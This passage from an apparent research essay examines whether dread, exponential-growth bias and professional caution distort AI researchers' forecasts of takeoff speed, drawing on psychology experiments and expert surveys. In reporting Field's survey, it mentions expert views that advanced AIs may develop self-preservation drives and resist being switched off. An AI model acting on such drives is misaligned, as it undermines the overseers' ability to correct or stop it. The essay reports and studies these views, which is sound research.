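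Riskind and colleagues measure the habit with the Looming Maladaptive Style Questionnaire. People imagine themselves in six short scenes, three with a physical danger, such as a car accident, and three with a social threat, such as rejection. For each scene they rate, among other things, whether the threat is staying constant or growing, and how much they picture it getting steadily worse. Scores are fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.83 between tests six months apart and 0.63 over a year. Yeo and colleagues (2020) pooled 61 studies and found that scores had a moderate link with anxiety and a weaker one with depression. In several studies, scores predicted anxiety even after researchers controlled for how likely people thought the bad outcome was. The sense that a danger is speeding up therefore seems partly separate from the belief that it is likely.

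Much of the experimental work examines how perceived movement affects fear. Films of an approaching tarantula frighten people more than films of a stationary or retreating one, while an approaching rabbit has no such effect. In an experiment by Riskind and Maddux, the approaching tarantula mainly frightened people whom the researchers had led to feel unable to cope with it. This fits the explanation that the forecast causes the feeling. On this theory, an AI researcher who concludes that progress will accelerate beyond anyone's control has the kind of belief that produces anxiety.

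Some evidence also supports the reverse. People rate a germ, a stranger in an elevator or a stinging insect as faster and more active when it is labeled "threatening". These ratings are closer to judged speed than the button presses are. However, they are impressions of how quick something seems, and a person could call a germ "fast" without any view on how many hours an infection takes.

*Understanding animal fears*, which compares Riskind's theory with a rival, raises the more basic objection that the link between looming and fear in some of the early studies may be spurious, because beliefs about a threat tend to go together. Someone who sees a spider as rushing toward them probably also sees it as dangerous and hard to control, and those beliefs could produce the fear on their own. A survey about AI would have the same problem, because people who expect a fast takeoff usually also expect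 it to be harder to control.

### Events that feel close

People can also feel that a future event is near without changing their estimate of when it will happen. In *Feeling Close*, Van Boven, Kane and colleagues (2010) asked 84 students to name something in the next three months that they were either dreading or looking forward to. The students then described it either emotionally or in a detached way, and rated how far off it felt on a nine-point scale. Emotional description made events feel closer by almost the same amount whether they were dreaded (3.87 versus 5.11) or welcome (5.47 versus 6.73), although dreaded events felt closer overall.

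Another of their experiments measured both how close an event felt and how many minutes away people thought it was. Fifty students learned that in 15 minutes some of them would each dance alone, in front of the others, to the song "Whip It". The students who had to dance felt that the event was closer than the observers did (3.64 against 4.88 on a ten-point scale, where lower scores meant closer), but the two groups gave similar estimates of the minutes remaining. Van Boven and colleagues concluded that emotion makes events seem psychologically closer but not objectively closer.

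That conclusion may be too strong for a forecast about AI. The students knew when the dancing would start, so their estimates had little room to differ. Nobody knows when a takeoff will start or how long it will last, and feelings may influence an estimate more when there is no schedule to check it against. Still, the result is a reason to distrust surveys that ask whether takeoff will be "fast" or "soon" without attaching numbers. Two researchers who expect a takeoff to last four years might choose different words because one is more frightened.

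In a further experiment, 24 students waiting to dance listened to recordings of whale songs. Some were told that the songs might cause anxiety and fear, and the rest were told that the songs had no effect on mental performance. In the second group, students who felt stronger emotion also had a much stronger sense that the dance was close (a correlation of −0.82). This link disappeared among the students who were told the songs might cause anxiety. The sample was tiny, but the result suggests that people treat their own agitation as a sign that an event is near unless they have another explanation for it.

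### From seconds to years

These experiments dealt with seconds, inches and personal events, not forecasts about technology. A takeoff forecast covers months or decades of research by thousands of people and machines. An expert cannot see a takeoff expanding in their field of view, and has to reason about quantities such as r, which measures how strongly research effort improves AI software. The German survey by Brauner and colleagues came closer in subject and found no link between disliking an AI development and expecting it, but it did not ask about speed.

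Vagnoni and colleagues suggest that pressing the button early is a useful error because it leaves extra time to fight or flee. A forecaster might deliberately shorten an estimate for the same reason, just as one might raise a probability to allow for the harm of underestimating it.

Even if fear makes people expect AI milestones too early, its effect on the takeoff speed they expect is not obvious, because takeoff is the interval between two milestones. Suppose a calm forecaster expects human-level AI in four years and far more capable AI in eight, a takeoff of four years. The table shows how fear might change this forecast.

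| Effect of fear | Human-level AI | AI far beyond human level | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years away | 8 years away | 4 years |
| Both waits shrink by a quarter | 3 | 6 | 3 years |
| Both milestones move one year earlier | 3 | 7 | 4 years |
| Only the second moves, by two years | 4 | 6 | 2 years |
| Only the first moves, by one year | 3 | 8 | 5 years |

In the last case, fear makes the expected takeoff slower. The button-press experiments timed a single arrival, so they bear more directly on timelines than on takeoff speed and can't show which row is the most realistic. A better test would randomly assign AI researchers to read either a frightening or a dry account of the same data, then ask when they expect each of the two milestones.

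### Straight lines and exponential growth

People also misjudge speed, independently of fear, when they project exponential growth as a straight line. If an AI capability doubles every six months, it is 16 times as large after two years. Someone who extends the first doubling in a straight line expects the same absolute gain every six months, so they predict that the capability will be only five times as large after two years and will take seven and a half years to reach 16 times. If r is 1.2, so that each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, the capability grows about 32-fold in two years and the straight-line estimate is even further off.

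Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) found that people underestimate growth when they continue an exponential series by intuition. If a quantity follows y = e^(bx), each step multiplies it by e^b. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* explains that people answered as if the multiplier were αe^(βb), with α equal to 1 or a little above and β typically below 0.2. For a quantity that doubles at every step, an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 give a multiplier of 2^0.2, or about 1.15. People would then expect 15% growth at the next step instead of 100%, which is worse than drawing a straight line. As that title indicates, seeing more of the series did not help.

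People also make this error outside laboratory tests with number series. In March 2020, participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that even people with advanced training in mathematics make the error.

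Underestimating exponential growth pushes people toward slow-takeoff forecasts whether they are frightened, hopeful or indifferent. But the size of the error depends heavily on how the growth is described. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) told 459 Swiss students about a country with 974 infections. Some students learned that cases were growing by 26% a day and others that they were doubling every three days, which is the same rate. Asked how many people would be infected after 30 days, the first group gave a median answer of 15,000 and the second 256,000. The correct answer is about a million.

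Other students had to say how long it would take to reach a million cases. Their median answer was 30 days, which is correct, under both descriptions of the growth. For a slower epidemic, where the right answer was about 80 days, the medians were 90 and 80. Questions about takeoff speed are also about how long it takes to reach a threshold, so the usual finding that people grossly underestimate growth may exaggerate the problem. But the students knew the growth rate and could assume it would stay the same. An AI forecaster has to estimate the rate first, and may do so by extending a curve by eye.

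*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) found that people predicted an epidemic much more accurately from charts with a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth is a straight line. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that people also make smaller errors with shrinking quantities. They might therefore judge AI progress better from the falling cost of a fixed task than from rising capability. AI researchers routinely use logarithmic charts and doubling times, so they may be less prone to the error than the students were. Forecasters' track records would show how far they have actually underestimated AI progress.

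A forecaster who expects less than exponential growth isn't always making a mistake. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, point out that most or all exponential growth eventually meets a limit, so a curve that levels off may describe the long run better. A forecast of slow takeoff doesn't by itself show whether the forecaster is drawing a straight line out of habit or has good reason to think that computing power will run short.

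The error could also create a correlation between dread and expected speed that dread did not cause. People who have learned to think in doublings will tend to expect a faster takeoff than people who think in straight lines, and some of them will find this frightening. In a survey, the most fearful respondents would then expect the fastest takeoff because they understood the arithmetic better. Researchers could check for this by including a question like the one about the Swiss epidemic and comparing respondents who answered it equally well.

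## Expert judgment in other hazardous fields

Unlike most volunteers in the experiments on feeling, AI researchers know a great deal about what they are judging, and that knowledge might reduce the influence of feeling. Researchers have tested for this effect among toxicologists, nuclear scientists, life insurers and financial professionals. They measured how risky a hazard seemed, how often people thought it killed, or how much money people would gamble, so the results apply to forecasts of takeoff speed only by analogy.

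### Toxicologists and the same set of results

In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic compared 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology with 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, using a survey first published in 1992. Toxicologists learn in training that any substance is poisonous at a high enough dose, so they want to know how much of a chemical someone has taken in. The public tended to see chemicals as either safe or dangerous, and to treat even a small exposure to a carcinogen as almost certain to cause harm.

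But the toxicologists disagreed sharply about whether animal tests show what a chemical does to people, although much of their work depends on such tests. Their answers also varied with their employer. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Intuitive Toxicology II*, for which they wrote to all 490 members of the Canadian Society of Toxicology in 1993 and received 150 replies. The table gives the share of toxicologists in each type of job who agreed with two statements about animal tests.

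| Statement | Industry | Academia | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's (Canada) | 68.2% | 71.7% | 68.4% |
| If a study finds that a chemical causes cancer in animals, it is reasonably sure to do so in humans (Canada) | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| The same statement about cancer (United States) | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |

In Canada, every group had less confidence in a test that had found cancer than in animal tests generally, but the drop was 26 points in industry and only 12 or 13 elsewhere. People in industry may examine unwelcome results more critically than welcome ones, which could explain the larger drop. But they also had more experience testing products and working with human subjects, and may have known of more cases in which animal results did not apply to people. Each group had only 37 to 60 people, so the Canadian gap could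 be due to chance, although the American gap was in the same direction and larger.

Slovic and colleagues also gave all the Canadian toxicologists the same table of results from two-year studies of an unnamed chemical in male mice, female mice, male rats and female rats. The toxicologists graded the evidence of cancer in each study using standard definitions. Only eight gave the same four grades as the majority of an official expert panel.

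Toxicologists' interpretations of the evidence were related to how dangerous they found the world in general. The researchers averaged each person's risk ratings for 38 hazards, including cigarettes, crime, street drugs and nuclear power. Toxicologists with higher averages were more likely to judge the unnamed chemical a probable human carcinogen (a correlation of 0.19) and less likely to accept a trace of it in indoor air (−0.24). These correlations are small and leave about 95% of the variation unexplained. Many of the 38 hazards were also chemical, so a considered view of chemicals could explain both the risk ratings and the judgments about this chemical. But toxicology doesn't easily explain why people who rated nuclear power as riskier also tended to rate street drugs as riskier (0.32). Temperament, or a habit of choosing the high end of any scale, seems a more likely explanation for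 that.

These toxicologists are in much the same position as two AI researchers who read the same published estimates of r but lean toward opposite views on takeoff speed. If the comparison holds, temperament explains only a little of the researchers' disagreement.

### Field and employer among nuclear scientists

Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, studied the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear energy and its waste. Life scientists saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities or in state and local government saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organizations or in private research laboratories.

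*Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, gives more detail on what appears to be the same survey. The scientists sampled were members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico. About 25% of them thought that permanent storage of nuclear waste posed "extreme" or "a lot of" risk, compared with 56% of the general public in the same states. Political ideology helped predict how risky state legislators found nuclear waste, but not how risky scientists found it. Expertise may therefore weaken some influences on judgment but not others.

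People may choose jobs that suit their views, as they may at AI companies, so the link with employer doesn't show that a salary changes anyone's mind. The link with field is also ambiguous. A biologist may know more about what radiation does to cells and a physicist more about how to contain it, and each may give most weight to the part of the problem they understand best. Economists and machine-learning researchers could disagree about takeoff for the same reason, without either group being more frightened. Respondents to the toxicologist and nuclear surveys answered only once, so the results can't separate these explanations.

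### Whether experts judge risk differently

The belief that experts judge risks more accurately than the public rests largely on one small study. In 1985 Slovic and two colleagues published risk ratings of 30 activities and technologies by 15 experts and three groups of other Americans. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the number of people each hazard kills in a year, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the other groups. Slovic and colleagues concluded that experts use "risk" to mean something like yearly deaths, while the public means something broader.

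*Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed this study and eight others and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) explains some of the problems with these studies. Nobody told the public groups in the 1985 study to count deaths, so they may have been answering a different question. The 15 experts are also unlikely to have had professional knowledge of hazards as different as nuclear power, mountain climbing and spray cans. Almost all the other studies compared experts' opinions with the public's without checking either against the facts. Experts also tend to differ from the public in sex, education and income, which are related to judgments of risk. More than three quarters of the Canadian toxicologists were men, for example,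 and the women among them tended to rate hazards as riskier.

The criticism is more convincing about experts' accuracy than about whether they differ from the public. About 84% of the Canadian toxicologists correctly rejected the idea that a person exposed to a carcinogen will probably get cancer some day, while fewer than 25% of a national sample of Americans recognized that such exposure does not make cancer likely. Differences in age and sex could hardly explain a gap that large.

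A fairer test of accuracy gives experts a task close to their own work. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, asked life insurance underwriters and university students to estimate how likely various events were to kill people. Both groups ranked the dangers fairly well but overestimated them, and the students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. The underwriters did somewhat better when they had to say how many times more deaths one hazard causes than another, but both groups underestimated these ratios.

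Lennart Sjöberg of the Stockholm School of Economics argued in *Risk perception, emotion and policy* (2003) that many of the scales researchers use to measure dread, such as ratings of whether a risk is voluntary or threatens future generations, don't measure emotion. In research on a proposed nuclear waste repository, people's answers to direct questions about fear and anxiety were only weakly related to their attitudes toward policy. The expected severity of the consequences mattered most.

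According to *A discussion of the limitations of the psychometric and cultural theory approaches*, the general properties of a hazard explain only about 20% of the variation in how risky people think it is, and the psychometric model looks more powerful only because researchers analyzed average ratings. Average ratings therefore do little to explain why experts disagree.

Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, also rejected the view that experts judge risk objectively while the public judges it emotionally. He argued that experts see about as much risk as the public does and that their judgments have the same structure, except that they judge the risks they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller.

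*Participant-focused analysis* responds to the complaint about averages with results suggesting that the same model can also account for differences between individuals. Slovic, who did much to develop the dread account, argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) that emotion, ideology and values influence scientists' views too, particularly when they are working at the limits of their expertise. Both sides therefore doubt that expertise makes people objective, but they disagree about how much of perceived risk comes from fear and how much from beliefs about consequences.

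A survey of dread among AI researchers needs to ask about fear directly, because someone who calls an intelligence explosion catastrophic and uncontrollable may have reached that conclusion calmly. If Sjöberg is right that people underrate the risks they manage, staff at AI companies probably underrate the harm their systems could do. They might still expect a fast takeoff, because a company that is raising money has a strong incentive to believe its technology will improve quickly.

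### Fear among financial professionals

Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion*, tried to change experts' feelings, whereas the surveys could only observe the feelings experts already had. At a financial trade fair, they showed 162 professionals an invented chart of either a booming or a crashing stock market and asked how they would invest in such a market. Those who saw the crash reported more fear.

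Each participant then received 200 Swiss francs and decided how much to bet on drawing a yellow ball from a box that held one yellow ball and one red one. A yellow ball paid two and a half times the stake and a red ball lost it, so every franc bet returned 1.25 francs on average. Everyone knew the odds were even, but participants who had seen the boom bet 57.7% of their money and those who had seen the crash bet 45.2%. Participants who traded often or knew more about finance reacted at least as strongly as the rest.

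In a second version of the gamble, the box held an unknown mixture of balls. Participants who had seen the crash chart also gambled less in this version, but their guesses about the share of yellow balls were not significantly more pessimistic. Their forecasts of whether the Swiss stock index would rise or fall over the next two years showed no effect either. The chart therefore made participants less willing to take risks, but the fear it produced had no detectable effect on what they expected to happen. With 162 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and a chart is much less frightening than a real crash.

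The result may not be robust. Koenig-Kersting and Trautmann, in *Countercyclical risk aversion*, repeated the experiment with students and found no effect on investment and no consistent change in emotion. A crashing market may frighten people whose living depends on markets but not students, or the original result may have been partly luck. Only another experiment with professionals could settle which explanation is right.

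If the original result holds, a frightened AI researcher might support a pause in development without having changed their forecast, so their policy views would be a poor guide to what they expect.

### Climate scientists and understatement

Experts can also have professional reasons to play down a danger. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to understate change, though they are often accused of exaggerating it. They pointed to studies showing that scientists had underpredicted some important effects of warming, especially in the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research. They also found overpredictions, but less often.

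Brysse and colleagues suggest that the cause is the profession's values. Scientists admire restraint, skepticism and a lack of emotion, so a dramatic conclusion can look unscientific before anyone has examined the evidence for it. A scientist who wants to keep colleagues' respect may demand stronger evidence for an alarming result than for a reassuring one. Brysse and colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama."

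Caution can also lead experts to leave something out. In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimeters by the end of the century, but these figures excluded future rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets because scientists could not yet model them well enough. The report stated this exclusion, but a reader who remembered only the numbers would in effect have assumed that such changes would add nothing to sea level.

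Brysse and colleagues inferred that a dislike of drama caused the underpredictions, based on the pattern of errors and what is known of scientific culture. Their explanation is plausible, but ordinary ignorance is hard to rule out. Climate models share many assumptions, so one gap in scientific understanding can make several forecasts too low at once.

### Two pressures on AI researchers

A forecaster who leaves out an intelligence explosion because nobody knows the value of r makes the same kind of choice the IPCC made about ice. The forecast will look sober and will usually predict a slow takeoff. Leaving out constraints on an explosion, such as scarce computing power, makes takeoff look faster instead. A forecaster can make either choice for technical reasons, without any strong feeling.

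Fear and professional caution could affect the same person at different moments. A researcher might privately expect a takeoff of two years, partly because the prospect is frightening, and then write "perhaps a decade" in a paper to avoid sounding like a crank. The published estimate could then be too long even though the private one was too short. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion is possible but stop short of predicting one. That could reflect professional restraint or honest uncertainty, and readers can't tell which from the text alone.

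Whether a forecast sounds dramatic also depends on the audience. A forecast of a two-year takeoff might damage a speaker's reputation at an economics conference, while a forecast of thirty years of gradual progress may look foolish to people who already expect an intelligence explosion. If experts in both groups want to seem sensible, their stated forecasts would then move apart. Suppose that 20 researchers all privately expect a takeoff of five years, but ten of them tell their colleagues two years and the other ten say twelve. If they gave the same answers in a survey, the results would show two opposed camps, even though all 20 agree, and an average of seven years, which none of them believes.

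Researchers could test whether concern for reputation shapes forecasts by collecting some anonymously and others under the forecasters' names. If it does, anonymity should change the forecasts, and in different directions in different groups. Fear should affect both anonymous and named forecasts, because anonymity doesn't make people less afraid.

### When expert intuition becomes reliable

Some experts make excellent intuitive judgments. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust such judgments, agreed on two conditions for trusting them in a joint 2009 article. The field must contain regular patterns, and the expert must have had long practice, with prompt feedback, in which to learn them.

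Wright and colleagues reach a similar view from studies of how well experts judge. An earlier review by Bolger and Wright found that experts performed well in six studies and poorly in nine. Weather forecasters do exceptionally well. When they give a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days. They have good models and plenty of data, give numerical probabilities every day, and soon find out whether it rained.

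Takeoff forecasting does badly on the first condition. There has never been a takeoff, so forecasters have no past cases to compare. AI progress does show some regular patterns, such as the steady gains in software efficiency from which researchers estimate r. But those patterns come from years when people did most of the research, so even an expert's excellent feel for the field may not apply to a period when machines would do that work.

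People who forecast AI takeoff get no prompt feedback. Nobody will know how long a takeoff lasts until it has happened, and there may be no second one to apply the lesson to. Life insurance underwriters have a milder version of this problem, since a policyholder may die 20 years after the underwriter judged the risk. Insurers instead assess junior underwriters by how closely they agree with senior ones, which teaches them to copy senior judgments whether or not those are right. Takeoff forecasters can likewise compare their views only with those of colleagues, and they can easily mistake agreement for evidence that they are right.

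Forecasts can also change what happens. Wright and colleagues borrow the example of a waiter who expects certain customers to tip badly, gives them poor service, receives a poor tip and takes this as proof of good judgment. Similarly, a forecast of fast takeoff might persuade investors to pay for the computing power that makes takeoff fast, or persuade governments to slow research until the forecast looks mistaken. In either case, the outcome would be weak evidence of how good the original judgment was.

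Experts can practice on smaller questions whose answers arrive soon enough to learn from, such as how well AI systems will score on a test next spring or how much cheaper a fixed task will become within a year. But this practice helps only if they record their forecasts and check them later. Wagenaar and Keren found that blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands a week, judged the frequency of certain hands no better than other people did, apparently because they had no reason to pay attention. Experts who learn to predict next year's test scores may also be no better at predicting what happens after AI takes over AI research.

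Wright and colleagues conclude that when experts cannot learn from outcomes, the most an analyst can do is make sure the experts' probabilities are consistent with one another. Suppose an expert gives a 60% chance that AI will reach human level by 2030, and a 50% chance that, if it does, AI far beyond human level will follow within two years. The expert must then give at least a 30% chance to AI far beyond human level by 2032, and anyone could point out that an answer of 10% was a mistake. But in the two studies that Wright and colleagues describe, people whose probabilities were more consistent were no better calibrated. A forecaster whose fear had raised all three probabilities together would also pass the check.

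## Surveys of AI researchers on takeoff

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask when human-level AI will arrive or how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Few have asked how long AI would take to go from human level to far beyond it, and the most recent surveys mostly ask about this indirectly.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters, who are generalists who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. The institute designed its late 2025 survey around the idea that AI improving AI could cause an explosion of capabilities. But the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers questions about a coding test, hiring, data centers and company valuations. The median expert expected the top AI companies' value per employee to rise by about 40% by the end of 2030,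 which is consistent with either a six-month takeoff in 2040 or no takeoff at all.

In 2026 the panel forecast when human-level AI would arrive, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It also forecast the chance of disasters under several assumed rates of AI progress, in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The disaster forecasts can show how much danger panelists think faster progress adds, but not how fast they expect progress to be. METR (2025), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, addressed takeoff more directly in a pilot survey on how much AI progress would accelerate, but the survey had only 18 participants.

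The largest published set of direct answers about takeoff still comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but a year later its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon".

### From human level to superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom (2016) made an early attempt to quantify takeoff in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they invited about 550 people to take a survey and received 170 responses. They asked respondents to assume that AI could already do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to estimate the probability that it would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years after that, and within 30. The median answers were 10% and 75%.

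Answers varied widely among the four invited groups. The table also shows the probability each group gave to an extremely good or extremely bad long-run effect on humanity. The superintelligence figures are medians, and the outcome figures are means.

| Group | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years | Extremely good outcome | Extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 15% | 90% | 28% | 24% |
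| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 10% | 60% | 17% | 18% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 5% | 55% | 31% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 5% | 50% | 20% | 8% |

Of the 170 responses, 72 came from the general-intelligence conferences, so the overall figure of 75% depends heavily on whom Müller and Bostrom invited. A plain average of the four medians is about 64%.

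The group that expected the fastest takeoff also thought catastrophe most likely, as one would expect if dread made takeoff seem faster. But the same group gave an above-average chance to an extremely good outcome, so its members seem to have expected extremes of both kinds. Selection could explain this even if feelings had no effect. People who think artificial general intelligence would change little have less reason to attend a conference on it, so those who do attend probably already believe it would be powerful.

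### Three questions about an intelligence explosion

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports AI Impacts' October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted. The survey defined human-level AI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent answered one of three questions about an intelligence explosion, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the exact wording.

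| Question, in brief | Responses | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the argument for an intelligence explosion broadly correct? | 299 | About even chance (41–60%) |
| After human-level AI, will technological progress speed up dramatically, for example tenfold? | 298 | 20% within 2 years, 80% within 30 |
| After human-level AI, will AI become vastly better than humans at all professions? | 282 | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |

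The argument in the first row is that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. About 29% of respondents called the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, and 47% called it unlikely or quite unlikely. The word "could" makes these answers hard to interpret, because a person can accept that something could happen without expecting it.

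The question about AI becoming vastly better than humans comes closest to measuring takeoff speed. Taken at face value, the median answers imply about a 10% chance of a takeoff lasting under two years, a 50% chance of one lasting between two and 30 years, and a 40% chance of a longer one or none. The middle range covers most of the dispute between fast and slow takeoff, so a researcher sure that takeoff will last three years would give the same answers as one sure that it will last 25.

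These medians have hardly changed. They were the same in 2022, and the only difference in 2016 was a median of 50% rather than 60% for vastly better AI within 30 years. Other answers changed a good deal between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was released and two widely publicized letters warned of the dangers of AI. The date by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047, while the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. If general alarm about AI had driven all these answers, the probabilities of fast takeoff and of an extremely bad outcome should have risen as the timelines shortened. But many people answer such questions in round numbers, so a median of 10% can stay the same even when quite a few people become more worried.

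### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years, even though the two events seem nearly the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Before the occupation question, respondents had to estimate when machines could do the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, but that seems unlikely to account for a 69-year gap. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the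 reason.

A smaller change in the question format also had a large effect on the forecasts. Half the respondents saw fixed probabilities and supplied years, such as the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing. The other half saw fixed years and supplied probabilities. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance after 17 years in the first format and 34 years in the second.

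The takeoff questions all used fixed years, so if the same effect applies to them, they make researchers seem to expect a slower takeoff than they would have described in the other format. Wording effects also make it risky to calculate takeoff speed by subtracting one survey date from another, because dates from different question formats could be decades apart even if respondents thought the events would happen together.

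Each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts who turn these into a single forecast must also use judgment, both in fitting a curve to each person's answers and in combining the curves.

Sometimes a survey question's wording leaves it unclear what the answers measure. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that its average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the experts had instead been asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid", would have answered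 25%. The institute has since corrected its report.

Any study of how feelings affect these forecasts has to account for wording effects of this size. If a survey of frightened researchers and a survey of calm ones used different question formats, the two groups' forecasts could differ by a factor of two because of the formats alone.

### When experts want AGI and what they believe about it

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

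Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They also said when they thought people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options were never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. None of the questions concerned takeoff speed.

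Field found two clusters of belief. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. They also tended to want AGI sooner. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

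The evidence doesn't show that experts divide neatly between these two views, which Field calls distinct worldviews. The weakest correlation Field counted as a link was 0.25, at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many experts could hold a mixture of both views. The safety researchers, though few, may also have strengthened the pattern. They gave the statement about turning AIs off an average rating of 1.29, compared with 2.93 among academics and 2.71 in industry.

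Beliefs about the off switch differed sharply depending on when respondents wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon rated the statement 3.4 on average, and those who never wanted it rated it 1.8. This looks like wishful thinking, since people who long for AGI have a motive to trust the off switch and people who hate the idea have a motive to doubt it.

But the same link would appear if wishes had no effect on anyone's beliefs. Suppose two experts agree that AGI under human control would be a gain of 1 and that losing control of it would be a loss of 10. If p is the chance of losing control, building AGI is worthwhile when 1 − p is greater than 10p, or when p is below 1/11 (about 9%). An expert who trusts the off switch and puts p at 5% should want AGI, and one who doubts it and puts p at 20% should not. Their wishes match their beliefs about the off switch, even though they have the same values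 and neither is biased. A forecast of fast takeoff could just as reasonably lead an expert to want delay.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare experts whose wishes differ for reasons that are not evidence about AI. An expert with an incurable illness, for example, has an unusually strong reason to want AGI soon, but the illness is not evidence about whether an off switch would work. If such experts trusted the off switch more than healthy colleagues with the same training did, wishful thinking would be the better explanation.

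Field also found that experts who knew more about AI safety tended to be more worried. Those more familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that some skeptics may not know the arguments. However, people who are already worried may also read more about AI safety.

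Grace and colleagues mention this second possibility when discussing a similar finding, though the size of that finding is unclear. One of their tables shows that 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them. Another table gives a median of only 5% for both groups, which is hard to reconcile with the 71%. On a direct question about human extinction or a similar disaster, the medians were 9% and 5%.

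### A vivid scenario and a public talk

Field's survey included a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. One passage was a summary of the dangers by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. Another was a well-known warning by Bill Joy that deals mainly with other technologies. The third, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, described a vivid, emotionally powerful scenario set in the near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor human extinction.

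Respondents became slightly more concerned about AI risk after reading, but Field found no significant difference between the passages. It would be easy to conclude that emotional writing has no effect on experts, but the experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. With two groups of that size and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the smallest difference that researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting is about

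(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/22) ≈ 0.85 standard deviations.

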